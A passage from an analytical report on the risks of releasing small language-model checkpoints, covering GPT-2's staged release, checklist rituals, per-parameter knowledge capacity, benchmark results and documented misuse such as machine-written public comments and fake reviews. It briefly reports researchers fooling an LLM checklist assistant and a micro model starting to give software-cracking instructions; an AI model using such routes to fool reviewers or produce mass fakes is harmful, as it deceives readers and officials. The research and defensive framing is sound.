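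The two sides are partly concerned with different harms. Transformer focuses on catching the first model that could help design a biological weapon. Puri is mostly worried about fraud, fake images and propaganda, which do not require the most advanced model. Hooker also wants more attention paid to the models people already use. A filter that finds the most advanced models may work well for catching the model Transformer is concerned about but be nearly useless against the harms that worry Puri. It also does not show that the models it lets through are safe, so authors who treat small size as proof of safety rely on it more heavily than Heim and Koessler do.

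A crude measure can still be informative when the differences are enormous. The largest model in the scaling study took about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, about 14 million times less than the European limit, and Monad took about 170,000 times less than the limit. Even if the techniques Hooker lists were worth 20 times more compute to the first of these models, it would remain almost 700,000 times below the limit. Aya outperformed BLOOM, a model 22 times its size, but a 70-million-parameter model would have to make up a hundredfold difference to match the 7-billion-parameter models in Puri's evidence on persuasion.

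## The view that every release deserves some care

Some researchers would take precautions with a new model even if everyone agreed that it was harmless. They argue that published weights can't be withdrawn and that developers are not neutral judges of their own work. They also expect people who skip precautions on harmless models to skip them on dangerous ones. The precautions can be light, such as checking the training data for personal information, running a short test for misuse or asking someone outside the project for an opinion.

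### What nobody can undo

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it, restrict it or switch it off, but it can't do this to copies that other people have downloaded. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later. Even a plan to publish in steps can fail. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

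The argument that a release can't be undone applies to a file of any size, but a precaution still has to prevent enough harm to justify the effort and delay. Irreversibility makes a harm worse, because it can continue for as long as people keep copies, but no more likely, and for a small checkpoint the probability may be tiny. An hour spent checking the training data could be worthwhile, while a delay of several months probably would not be.

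### GPT-2 in four stages

This view goes back to OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019. The case is dated, since anyone can now download models far stronger than the one OpenAI held back, but few other release decisions are documented in as much detail.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages. It announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, and warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. Even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half of GPT-2's samples were reasonable.

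OpenAI published only the smallest of the four versions, with code for generating text from it. It withheld the larger models' weights and the training data and code. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work anyway, but expected fewer to do so at first and the field to gain time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI published the model under a standard open-source licence and added a request to use GPT-2 responsibly and label its output. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Toby Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce that request. A member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that such licences are not practically enforceable around the world.

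In May OpenAI described its plan as a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions over time and study the effects of each before releasing the next. It also began sharing the two largest versions with outside partners. By August these partners included Cornell University, which studied how readers responded to the text.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Readers' credibility score, out of 10 |
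|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | None reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Even the smallest version is larger than any small checkpoint, and OpenAI never withheld it. The case is therefore a poor precedent for withholding the weights of a 50-million-parameter model, though it gives more support for thinking about the decision and explaining it.

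OpenAI had more than one motive. A senior staff member told Shevlane that people who saw the model in 2018 had urged OpenAI not to release it before the US midterm elections. Two of the interviewees also called the decision partly symbolic, and the senior one expected publication habits to matter a great deal within five years. OpenAI also wanted to speak first. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed generating long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related model, and OpenAI's staff expected Google to release its work in the usual way.

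### What OpenAI learned by waiting

Roughly doubling GPT-2 from 355 to 774 million parameters raised its credibility score by 0.65 points, and doubling it again added only 0.19. OpenAI took the small second gain as a reason to publish the full model. An earlier Cornell result had made it more cautious. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although OpenAI explained in August that a person had selected the samples. The scores cover no model smaller than 355 million parameters, so they cannot show how small a model must be before its text no longer convinces readers.

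OpenAI also looked for misuse. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. One of its partners had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. This kind of monitoring is bound to miss a lot, because a person who runs a downloaded model sends nothing back to the developer.

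The search for a technical defence was less successful. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but a practical detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If machines wrote 1% of a million posts and the detector was wrong about 5% of posts of either kind, it would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, presents staged release as a way to make time for analysing risks and benefits. GPT-2's release provided that time, but nine months were not enough to produce a reliable defence.

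### How soon others caught up

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Shevlane puts the computing cost of replication at $25,000 to $50,000. Google let some of the people who tried it use its machines for free.

In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a similar model for writing fake news articles, along with models for detecting them. The project had taken less than two months. At first the team did not put its largest generator online, but it published the training code and sent the model to researchers who asked, after checks that Shevlane considers very insecure. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced a copy of the full GPT-2 after some 200 hours of work, though it was much worse than the original. Two graduate students at Brown University put a closer copy online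 in August. Salesforce released a model of 1.6 billion parameters in September.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, because a malicious person had to wait about four to seven months to download something similar to the full model. The delay depended on the cost of training, so withholding a small checkpoint that is cheap to train would gain far less time.

Staged release also needs other laboratories to cooperate, and the field is badly organised for that. The papers at ICML 2020, another large machine-learning conference, came from nearly 500 organisations, whose researchers all build their careers by publishing. Neither the Brown students nor the Salesforce team consulted OpenAI's policy staff before releasing their models.

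### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Some researchers thought OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Shevlane explains that this suspicion was hard to avoid because a laboratory that holds a model back has to say that the model can do something new and powerful, which is also how laboratories claim scientific credit. Many researchers saw only a small advance in GPT-2. One remarked, "So it's dangerous now," after noting that it had beaten the previous best result on a standard test by 0.8 points.

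A more serious complaint was that secrecy hindered research on defences. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, told Shevlane that the biggest danger was not releasing such models, because researchers would have no answer when adversaries built better ones. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Neither objection applies to light precautions such as documentation.

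Some defenders of the delay cared less about GPT-2 than about its successors. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

This argument changed Leahy's mind about publishing the copied model. Leahy had planned to release it, and a call with OpenAI about Russian disinformation was not quite enough to change that plan. The norm at the time, Leahy told Shevlane, was "publish everything or we will make fun of you." Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of superintelligent AI, granted that publishing the model would do little direct harm, but described the delay as an early attempt to establish caution before far more powerful systems arrived. Leahy agreed at once and kept the model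 private.

The habit spread a little. Hugging Face and the start-up AI21 Labs also held back larger models in 2019. Salesforce did not hold back its model, but its researchers discussed the ethics of the release at length and consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and other groups together. They argued that publishing the model would help others study and counter its misuse. In these few cases, the practice of giving reasons for a release perhaps spread more easily than the practice of delaying one.

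None of this shows that taking care over a harmless model makes people more careful with a dangerous one. Showing that would require a study that followed the same researchers over several releases, and nobody seems to have done one. The effect could also be the opposite, since people who hear warnings about models that then do no visible harm may start ignoring warnings.

### Who should judge a release

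The Partnership on AI later published six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Its work on publication norms raises the question of whether researchers who declare their own models safe are the right people to judge. They know the technology, but few have training in risk assessment or the social knowledge to foresee how others will use it. Their incentives can also bias their judgment in either direction, since careers depend on publishing while companies may gain from secrecy.

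One suggestion is a pool of outside advisers, including security experts, social scientists and science-fiction writers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access to a model. Testers could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would cut them off.

Requiring a review board for every 20-million-parameter checkpoint would be excessive. The Partnership on AI acknowledges that red tape could delay research, burden small organisations and lead people to avoid review altogether. It suggests identifying low-risk work quickly so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest. It also considers a system like biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions as the hazard increases. Small checkpoints would presumably belong at the lowest level, where some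 routine rules still apply.

The Partnership lists several ways to delay the release of riskier work. Developers can announce a fixed release date, wait for a particular event or set a date to reconsider. The Partnership expects these measures to delay misuse and make it less convenient, but not to prevent it permanently. It thinks publishing as openly as possible is probably the responsible choice in most cases.

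### Whether the statements become a ritual

If routine care means filling in a form, authors may learn to do it without thinking. They would then bring the same carelessness to dangerous models, which would weaken the argument from habit.

Conferences have some experience with this. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, and the accompanying ethics review affected a few papers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that of 13 papers with strong technical reviews that went to ethics advisers, NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

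The value of the statements was more doubtful. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) reports that authors tended to write more about benefits than harms, and points to incentives to play down harm and a lack of reasons to engage deeply. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that authors also had little official guidance. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) adds institutional pressure and an unclear purpose to these problems, but still identifies benefits in the practice.

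The largest recent study, *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026), examined the checklist forms for 3,214 papers from the 2025 EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. One compulsory question asks whether the authors discussed potential risks of their work, and by Jinnath and Zhao's count 53% dismissed it. In the main track, about 45% of the explanations for answering "no" to any question were blank or had at most ten words. The question on risks had the highest share of blanks, at 17.1%. In addition, 15.5% of main-track papers had contradictory answers, such as a "no" to using or creating any data, code or models followed by a "yes" to a question about them.

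This is good evidence of carelessness, but weaker evidence that authors ignored real dangers. The 17.1% is a share of 223 "no" answers, or about 38 papers. Ten words can be a good explanation, as Jinnath and Zhao concede, and some projects have few risks to discuss. An honest "no" is also more useful than a false "yes", which authors may have reason to give. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates, although better papers may have had more to report.

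Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues (2024) observe in *ACL Ready* that authors often complete this checklist at the last moment, when it is too late to change much about the research.

NeurIPS tried to help authors before they submitted their papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant built on GPT-4 that compared each checklist answer with the paper and suggested improvements. It covered all 15 questions, including the one on safeguards. Authors used it voluntarily and made 234 submissions to it. More than 70% of the 78 who answered a later survey found it useful, though 20 of the 52 who described problems said it was inaccurate. In 40 cases authors submitted a paper to it twice, generally with longer justifications the second time. The experiment had no control group, so the assistant may not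 have caused the changes.

Goldberg and colleagues also tried to fool the assistant by having an AI system rewrite the justifications with invented content, and the assistant judged the rewritten versions more leniently. Today's models would make a more accurate assistant than GPT-4, but they would also invent more convincing content. This counts against a minimum word count, one of Jinnath and Zhao's proposals, because an author with a chatbot can produce a long answer in seconds. Their proposal that reviewers look harder at papers that do not discuss risks is more promising, if the reviewers have something to check.

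People who release small checkpoints could easily take some care. They could report which texts the model learned from, whether anyone filtered those texts for hazardous subjects, and what the largest checkpoint produced when somebody tried to misuse it. These details would be more useful to a reviewer than the statement that a model is too small to be dangerous.

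## What a model of this size can know and do

The largest checkpoint that Kricheli and colleagues released can store about 19 megabytes of facts, and the smallest can store little more than one. Models of this size can write a few good sentences of English or turn a request into a command for a phone, but they score close to chance on most exams and often get simple facts wrong.

### How much fits in a parameter

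Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage with made-up facts, so that they knew exactly how much there was to learn. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Because they drew every value from a list of known length, they could calculate that each person's facts came to about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. They wrote the biographies out in English, with different sentences each time, and trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters until each fact had come up 1,000 times. Then they worked out how many bits the model had learned per parameter:

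$$R = \frac{n\log_2(N_0/e^{p_1}) + n\log_2(S_0/e^{p_2})}{P}$$

Here n is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of facts and P the number of parameters. The model's losses on the names and on the facts are p₁ and p₂. If the model predicts the facts no better than chance, p₂ equals the natural logarithm of S₀ and the second term is zero. If it predicts them all perfectly, p₂ is zero and the term reaches its full value. Losses on ordinary words such as "she spent her early years in" don't count, because those words contain none of the facts.

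At its peak, R was just over 2 bits per parameter, and no model got above 2.3, however deep or wide it was. For the largest checkpoint in the scaling study, that gives

$$76.5\text{ million} \times 2 = 153\text{ million bits} \approx 19\text{ megabytes}$$

This would be enough for nearly 3 million of the invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li also estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain a little under 14 billion bits of knowledge, about 90 times as much as this. Bojie Li cites an estimate that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters.

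*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) later reported a higher figure. The researchers trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and a string carried 704. A model can predict random tokens better than chance only by memorising them. The amount memorised is the information in the strings minus the information still needed to reconstruct them using the model. As the researchers added more strings, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model of 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. At the same rate, the 76.5-million-parameter checkpoint could memorise about 34 megabytes.

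The two results differ mainly because answering questions about an invented person takes more than reproducing a random string. The model also has to learn how English sentences express the facts, and Allen-Zhu and Li don't count that toward its capacity. Longer training may also explain some of the gap. About 36,000 strings were enough to fill the 6.86-million-parameter model, which would have seen each of them more than 50,000 times. Morris and colleagues write that the earlier estimate came from quantization, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. This seems to be a mistake, because Allen-Zhu and Li calculated their 2 bits per parameter from the losses and quantized the models only afterwards. The 2-bit figure is more relevant to misuse, since a misuser wants answers to questions, while the 3.6-bit figure matters more to someone worried that a model will repeat private text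 word for word.

Both numbers come from training designed to fill the model to capacity, so neither describes an ordinary checkpoint well. When each fact came up only 100 times, Allen-Zhu and Li measured 1 bit per parameter. When they mixed in seven times as much junk text, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Labelling the useful text with its source, as if every Wikipedia paragraph began with "wikipedia.org", reduced the loss to a factor of 2. The scaling study made three passes over its data, so a fact that appeared in a single document came up only three times. The 19 megabytes are therefore an upper limit, and an ordinary checkpoint probably holds far less.

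Memorising the text itself wouldn't work either. The largest models in the scaling study saw up to 535 million tokens. At roughly 4 bits per token, that is about eight times what they could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues found that models with more data than they can hold stop storing individual passages and start learning general patterns. In their tests on deduplicated text, any training text that could be extracted from a model with enough training data was text the model could have predicted without memorising it.

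### What the vocabulary leaves over

The models in the scaling study store their vocabulary of 100,277 tokens twice, in one table for reading tokens in and another for predicting them. The length of each token's row depends on the width of the network. Multiplying it out gives the following split for five of the fourteen sizes:

| All parameters | Layers | Numbers per row | In the two tables | Everything else |
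|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.04 million | 24 | 24 | 4.81 million (96%) | 0.22 million |
| 19.4 million | 1 | 96 | 19.25 million (99%) | 0.15 million |
| 35.4 million | 8 | 160 | 32.1 million (91%) | 3.3 million |
| 55.5 million | 4 | 256 | 51.3 million (92%) | 4.2 million |
| 76.5 million | 24 | 256 | 51.3 million (67%) | 25.2 million |

The 19.4-million-parameter model has nearly four times as many parameters as the smallest one, but fewer of them outside its tables. The tables hold some information, such as which words are alike, but rows for rare tokens get very little training. If the tables held no facts, the largest model would have room for about 6 megabytes of facts and the smallest for 56 kilobytes, about the size of a long magazine article in plain text.

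Teams that want a useful small model avoid putting most of its parameters in the vocabulary table. Monad's table is small, but with Pleias's standard vocabulary it would have taken about 20 million parameters, according to a developer's post copied in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a vocabulary of 12,288 tokens and a single table for both reading and predicting them. The table takes up 22% of their 28.9-million-parameter model. Their model is about half the size of the 55.5-million-parameter model in the scaling study, but it has more than five times as many parameters outside the table.

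### Test scores and the chance level

Cheng and colleagues at the University of Washington and Meta built their micro models for smartwatches and smart glasses. A micro model writes the first few words of a reply on the device, and a large model in a data centre writes the rest. The researchers trained five versions from scratch on chat conversations and tested them alongside older and larger models.

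The table shows percentage accuracy on five of the tests. In PIQA, a model picks the more sensible of two ways to do an everyday task. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA have school science questions with four options.

| Model | Parameters | HellaSwag | PIQA | BoolQ | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 25 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
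| Micro model | 8.8 million | 27.6 | 52.9 | 43.4 | 24.8 | 23.6 |
| Micro model | 14.4 million | 26.8 | 54.2 | 60.5 | 26.1 | 25.2 |
| Micro model | 28.9 million | 28.5 | 57.2 | 59.8 | 25.2 | 24.2 |
| Pythia-70M (2023) | 70 million | 27.9 | 58.0 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 25.8 |
| Pythia-160M (2023) | 160 million | 31.3 | 62.2 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 28.2 |
| SmolLM2-135M-Instruct | 135 million | 42.9 | 67.1 | 43.1 | 28.0 | 33.4 |

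On both science tests, every model below 100 million parameters scores within a few points of guessing. Scores on BoolQ are higher, but about 62% of the answers in that test are "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" would get about 62%. Cheng and colleagues' claim that their models compete with much larger ones depends partly on BoolQ. On the average of all five tests, the 28.9-million-parameter model scores 39.0% and Pythia-160M 38.9%. Without BoolQ, the averages are 33.8% and 36.5%, compared with 31.3% for guessing and 42.9% for SmolLM2. The micro model matches Pythia-70M, which is more than twice its size and trained on far more text, but Pythia-70M also scores close to guessing on the science tests.

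Monad has stronger results than any of these would suggest for its size. Pleias reports close to 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. That is about the same as the 125-million-parameter *NRGPT* model. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a gap of nearly five points is very unlikely to be luck, but it is still small. A model that knew the answer to one question in fifteen and guessed the rest would score 30%. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) lists a current model of 752 million parameters that scores 47%. Monad also gets 8% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and 8% on HotPotQA, where an answer usually requires facts from two different articles. Both tests ask for free answers, so chance is practically zero and 8% reflects some ability, though Monad still fails more than nine times in ten.

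Developers of models this small don't seem to publish scores on standard instruction-following tests such as IFEval. The nearest substitute is a set of ratings by Cheng and colleagues, who had GPT-4o grade, on a scale of 1 to 5, the opening words of answers to everyday questions. The 8.8-million-parameter model averaged 2.33 and the 28.9-million one 3.01. The larger model scored 3.66 for clarity but only 2.25 for informativeness. These marks are generous because the grader had instructions not to penalise short or unfinished answers. Ten people who graded a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4o's grades.

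Tests of hazardous knowledge are harder still to interpret at this size. Research has tended to use larger models, such as the 6.9-billion-parameter ones in *Deep Ignorance*, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found their smaller models too weak for medical exams to give useful results. A model of this size would probably also score near chance on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology, and one could conclude very little from a score of 26%. Asking the model for harmful help and having an expert read the replies would be more informative.

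Cheng and colleagues gave their 28.9-million-parameter model 80 requests that a chatbot should refuse. It refused 31 of them, including one on hacking into an email account, presumably because it had learned the phrases of refusal from chat data. For others, such as one on cracking software, it began to give instructions. A large model then took over and steered 33 of the remaining 49 to a harmless reply. Where the final reply was harmful, a model of 235 billion parameters had written most of it. Nobody checked whether the small model could have finished any of the instructions correctly.

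### What the output looks like

The micro models' replies usually start well. When asked what would have happened if van Gogh had been successful in his lifetime, one model began, "Vincent van Gogh was a significant figure in". This opening is grammatical and on topic, but apart from the name it would fit almost any painter.

The errors tend to appear when the model has to name something. Asked to recommend a brand of skimmer for the kitchen, the 28.9-million-parameter model wrote, "For kitchen use, I would recommend the Rectum". It mistook TFLite Micro, a piece of software, for a company, and when asked the age of Seattle's Space Needle, it started to explain the size of "a space needle". A micro model also put the population of Seattle at "approximately 37 million people", which is phrased as a reliable source would phrase it but is about fifty times too high.

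The small model goes wrong more often as the text gets longer, at a fairly steady rate. Cheng and colleagues recorded how often the large model had to correct the small one instead of continuing its sentence. It did so in 3.7% of cases after 4 words, 8.4% after 8 and 16.4% after 16, which is a risk of about 1% per word. If that rate held, a 100-word answer would have about a two-in-three chance of containing an error, and a page of instructions would almost certainly contain one. This is an extrapolation from very short texts, but their other results are consistent with it. When the 28.9-million-parameter model wrote whole answers by itself, its average mark for style and coherence, ignoring factual errors, was 3.72 out of 5, against 4.59 for Qwen3-0.6B. It did worst on coherence and often repeated itself.

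Errors in the model's output may not matter much to someone who wants a hundred plausible words for a spam message, but one wrong quantity could make a laboratory procedure fail.

### Work that suits a small model

Small models do best when the answer is short, such as the first few words of a reply, or already in their input. Cheng and colleagues asked 15 people to compare answers that a large model wrote alone with answers whose first eight words came from the 28.9-million-parameter model. People saw no difference in 49% of cases, preferred the joint answer in 28%, and preferred the large model's in 23%. The small model produced its first four words in 55 milliseconds on a cheap single-board computer.

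Small models are also suited to autocompletion. In one test of this, LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage without being given options. *L20-Edu-135M* reports scores of 42.9% for SmolLM2-135M, 30.8% for the smallest GPT-2 and 12.3% for Pythia-160M. All three models are over the size limit, but the spread in their scores shows how much training matters at nearly the same size. In a narrow domain, even smaller models are enough. For example, TinyStories models with fewer than 10 million parameters write fluent stories.

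Small models are now also used for function calling, which means writing a line of structured text that tells a program what to do, such as setting a timer for ten minutes. In *Needle*, Ndubuaku describes a 26-million-parameter model that learned this from Google's Gemini, and argues that the task is "retrieval-and-assembly", not reasoning. The model matches the request to the name of a tool, copies out the details and puts them in the right format. Cactus, the company that makes Needle, trained it on 200 billion tokens and then for 45 minutes on examples of function calls. It beats several models of 270 to 600 million parameters at single calls, though Cactus adds that those models can do more and are better at conversation, and that small models can be "finicky".

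Its successor, Needle 2, has 45 million parameters and also extracts data from documents, classifies the mood of a text and fills in forms. According to Cactus, the whole model fits in a 14-megabyte file, or about 2.5 bits per parameter. Compressing a model this much may reduce how much it knows, though this hardly matters if the model copies its details from the request. Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce a model's capacity for facts, but that storing it in 4 bits cut the capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

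Code and long plans are different because the model has to come up with the steps itself. Cheng and colleagues removed code and mathematics templates from their training text and advise against expecting either from their models. Pleias lists arithmetic, editing, information extraction and creative writing among the things Monad learned, but not programming. Monad also can't yet hold a multi-turn conversation. Needle 2's examples of chained commands involve about three actions. A 50-million-parameter model might still learn to write short scripts in one language, but there is little sign so far of one that can do general programming.

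### Whether abilities appear suddenly

If abilities grow gradually with size, we can use tests on a few models to estimate roughly what slightly larger ones can do. If abilities appear suddenly, a developer could test a 70-million-parameter model, find no sign of an ability, and wrongly conclude that a 100-million-parameter model lacks it too.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected many tasks on which scores stayed near chance and then shot up. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that much of this came from the way researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the score counts only perfect answers, it is

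$$\text{success} = p^{10}$$

When p rises from 50% to 70%, success rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, and most people would still say that the model can't do the task. When p rises by the same amount again, to 90%, success rises to 35%, and the improvement becomes visible.

The micro models are a small example of the same effect. Across the five sizes, from 8.8 to 29.5 million parameters, their average rating for answers to everyday questions rose steadily from 2.33 to 3.04. On the four multiple-choice tests other than BoolQ, their average stayed between 32.2% and 33.8%, a point or two above guessing. The ratings show that the larger models are clearly better at something, though anyone who looked only at the multiple-choice tests would conclude that all five are about equally incapable. Michaelov and colleagues saw small and large models follow a similar course of learning, which also fits the gradual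 view, but they studied the prediction of single words and cite other research that found sudden shifts during training.

Schaeffer's reply is convincing about measurement but less reassuring about misuse than it seems. A recipe with one wrong step in ten is useless, so the strict score is often the one that matters. A model could improve smoothly at every step and still go from harmless to useful over a fairly small range of sizes. If improvement is gradual, measuring the single steps as well as the finished task can give warning of this change, but a multiple-choice test can't detect that improvement while models score near chance.

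The size at which scores jump above chance also changes with training methods. *NRGPT* recounts that versions of GPT-3 with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters scored 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Someone setting a minimum size for above-chance scores in 2020 would have put it above 6.7 billion parameters. Monad, with its question-and-answer training, scores a few points above chance with less than a hundredth of that number. Any such minimum therefore needs rechecking periodically, as does the yearly fall in the size required for a given score. This is a problem for rules about future models, but a developer can test a checkpoint that already exists.

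### What retrieval, tools and fine-tuning could add

Retrieval means looking up relevant text and putting it into the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have memorised it. It is the obvious remedy for a model with 19 megabytes of capacity, and Pleias trained Monad to use it. The company gives no scores with and without retrieval, so it is hard to say how much it helps at this size. The model still has to find the answer in the passage and combine it with information from other passages, and small models are weak at combining information.

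The scaling-study checkpoints could hardly use retrieval, because Kricheli and colleagues trained them on stretches of 256 tokens. The question, the retrieved passage and the answer would together have to fit in fewer than 200 words of English. Someone could extend this limit with further training, but it would be easier to start from a different model.

Tools work better because they do the difficult part. A 26-million-parameter model doesn't have to do arithmetic if it can call a calculator, or store facts if it can call a search engine. It still has to select the right tool and call it when needed, and Needle shows that this is possible for one command at a time. A larger model can also serve as a tool. When one completed sentences started by Cheng and colleagues' small model, the text's score rose from 3.72 to about 4.6. But nearly all of that ability comes from the larger model, and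 a person who can use it directly doesn't need the small one.

Nineteen megabytes is very little for the knowledge of the world, but it is plenty for a model fine-tuned on one subject. A thousand pages of plain text take up about 3 megabytes, so even the 76.5-million-parameter model might have room for the facts in a long technical manual, if training overwrites some of what it already holds. Teaching it those facts would be harder than this arithmetic implies. Allen-Zhu and Li needed hundreds of repetitions in varied wording to approach full capacity. Models trained on only one fixed wording could recite the text but answered almost no questions about it. A misuser could solve that problem by having a larger model rewrite the manual many times.

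Fine-tuning a model on a manual can make the manual easier to query, but the person doing it must already have the manual, so the model gains no facts that weren't already available to them. Fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to acquire dangerous knowledge. It may be a much better way to acquire a narrow skill, such as writing one kind of message over and over.

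## Whether training for one narrow task makes a small model harmful

Small models have done some potentially harmful tasks well. They have written fake restaurant reviews that most readers accepted, lured people into clicking on links, and guessed passwords better than the standard tools. Researchers set up these cases themselves, usually to expose a weakness or build a defence. They are still the best counterexamples to the claim that such models are too small to matter, because several of the models had fewer than 20 million parameters and one had fewer than a million.

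In each case, the researchers trained the model for one task on data from that task. A general small checkpoint has had no such training, so these cases are evidence against releasing one only to the extent that starting from it would have helped the researchers.

### Short texts that pass for human

In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, used a language model to flood a US government website with public comments on Idaho's proposal to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* reports that 1,001 of the 1,810 comments came from his program. When the comment period ended, Weiss told the federal agency in charge and withdrew his comments.

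The model was the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and is slightly too large to count as a small checkpoint. Weiss fine-tuned it on 18,896 comments people had submitted on similar plans in 17 other states. He then read 2,082 of the comments it generated and kept the 1,001, about half, that were coherent and relevant.

To find out whether people could spot the fakes, Weiss recruited judges online. They first had to classify six easy examples, and 108 of the 198 people who finished the survey got at least five right. On the test itself, these 108 were right 49.63% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They labeled 31% of the machine's comments and 33% of the human ones as machine-written. The result is strong, but it applies to comments that a person had already selected.

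People can also flood a website without a language model. In 2017 the US communications regulator received about 22 million comments on internet rules, and Weiss cites an analysis in which 96% came from programs that swapped phrases. Such a program can make 3⁸, or 6,561, versions of a sentence with eight parts and three wordings for each part. Analysts could recognise the phrase-swapped comments afterwards by their shared structure, but GPT-2's comments were harder to detect because they had no template.

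It is also unclear how much harm fake comments do. Weiss worries that they could drown out real ones and waste the time of officials, who must consider every relevant comment. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, calls the alarm over fake comments "over-wrought" and blames it on a misunderstanding of how agencies make rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) thought that even ChatGPT was unlikely to cause new problems for rulemaking. An agency is supposed to weigh arguments, not count votes, so a thousand versions of one argument should have little more effect than one. The website also had weak defences, accepting 897 comments from the same internet address before blocking it. Several federal groups later began to fix such weaknesses, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How I hacked the government (it was easier than you may think)*.

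Fake reviews are a better test of small models, because researchers have produced them with a much smaller network. In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017) trained a network from scratch on 617,000 five-star Yelp reviews. They do not give a parameter count, but the network had two layers of 1,024 units, which implies about 13 million parameters. It wrote one character at a time. The researchers could not specify which restaurant it should praise, so they used a separate program to replace the food words with ones that suited the target.

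Yao and colleagues then showed online workers sets of 20 reviews, up to five of them fake. With the most convincing setting, the workers caught only 16.2% of the fakes. Yao and colleagues conclude that the fakes were "largely indistinguishable" from real reviews, which is slightly too strong, because 40.6% of the reviews the workers marked as fake really were, compared with about 12.5% if they had marked reviews at random. They missed most of the fakes because they marked so few reviews. In a second survey, the fakes that readers accepted scored 3.15 out of 5 for usefulness, close to the 3.28 for real reviews.

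Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, repeated the idea with the smallest GPT-2. They asked 80 volunteers to pick the one real review from a set of four. The volunteers succeeded between 20.8% and 34.6% of the time, depending on the model and the website, compared with 25% for guessing. They made only about 130 choices for each of the eight combinations of model and website (1,025 in total), so most of these results are consistent with guessing.

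Reviews and comments suit a small model because they are short and repetitive, and readers rarely check the facts in them. The micro models for smartwatches make an error every hundred words or so, which would not spoil most restaurant reviews. Weiss kept his comments to between 75 and 100 words because longer ones would have given more chances for error.

### Catching a small model with another one

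Yao and colleagues also used small networks to detect the fakes. They trained one network on machine-written reviews and another on real ones, then measured which of the two predicted a new review better. They called the review fake if

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\log\frac{P_F(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)}{P_R(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)} > 0$$

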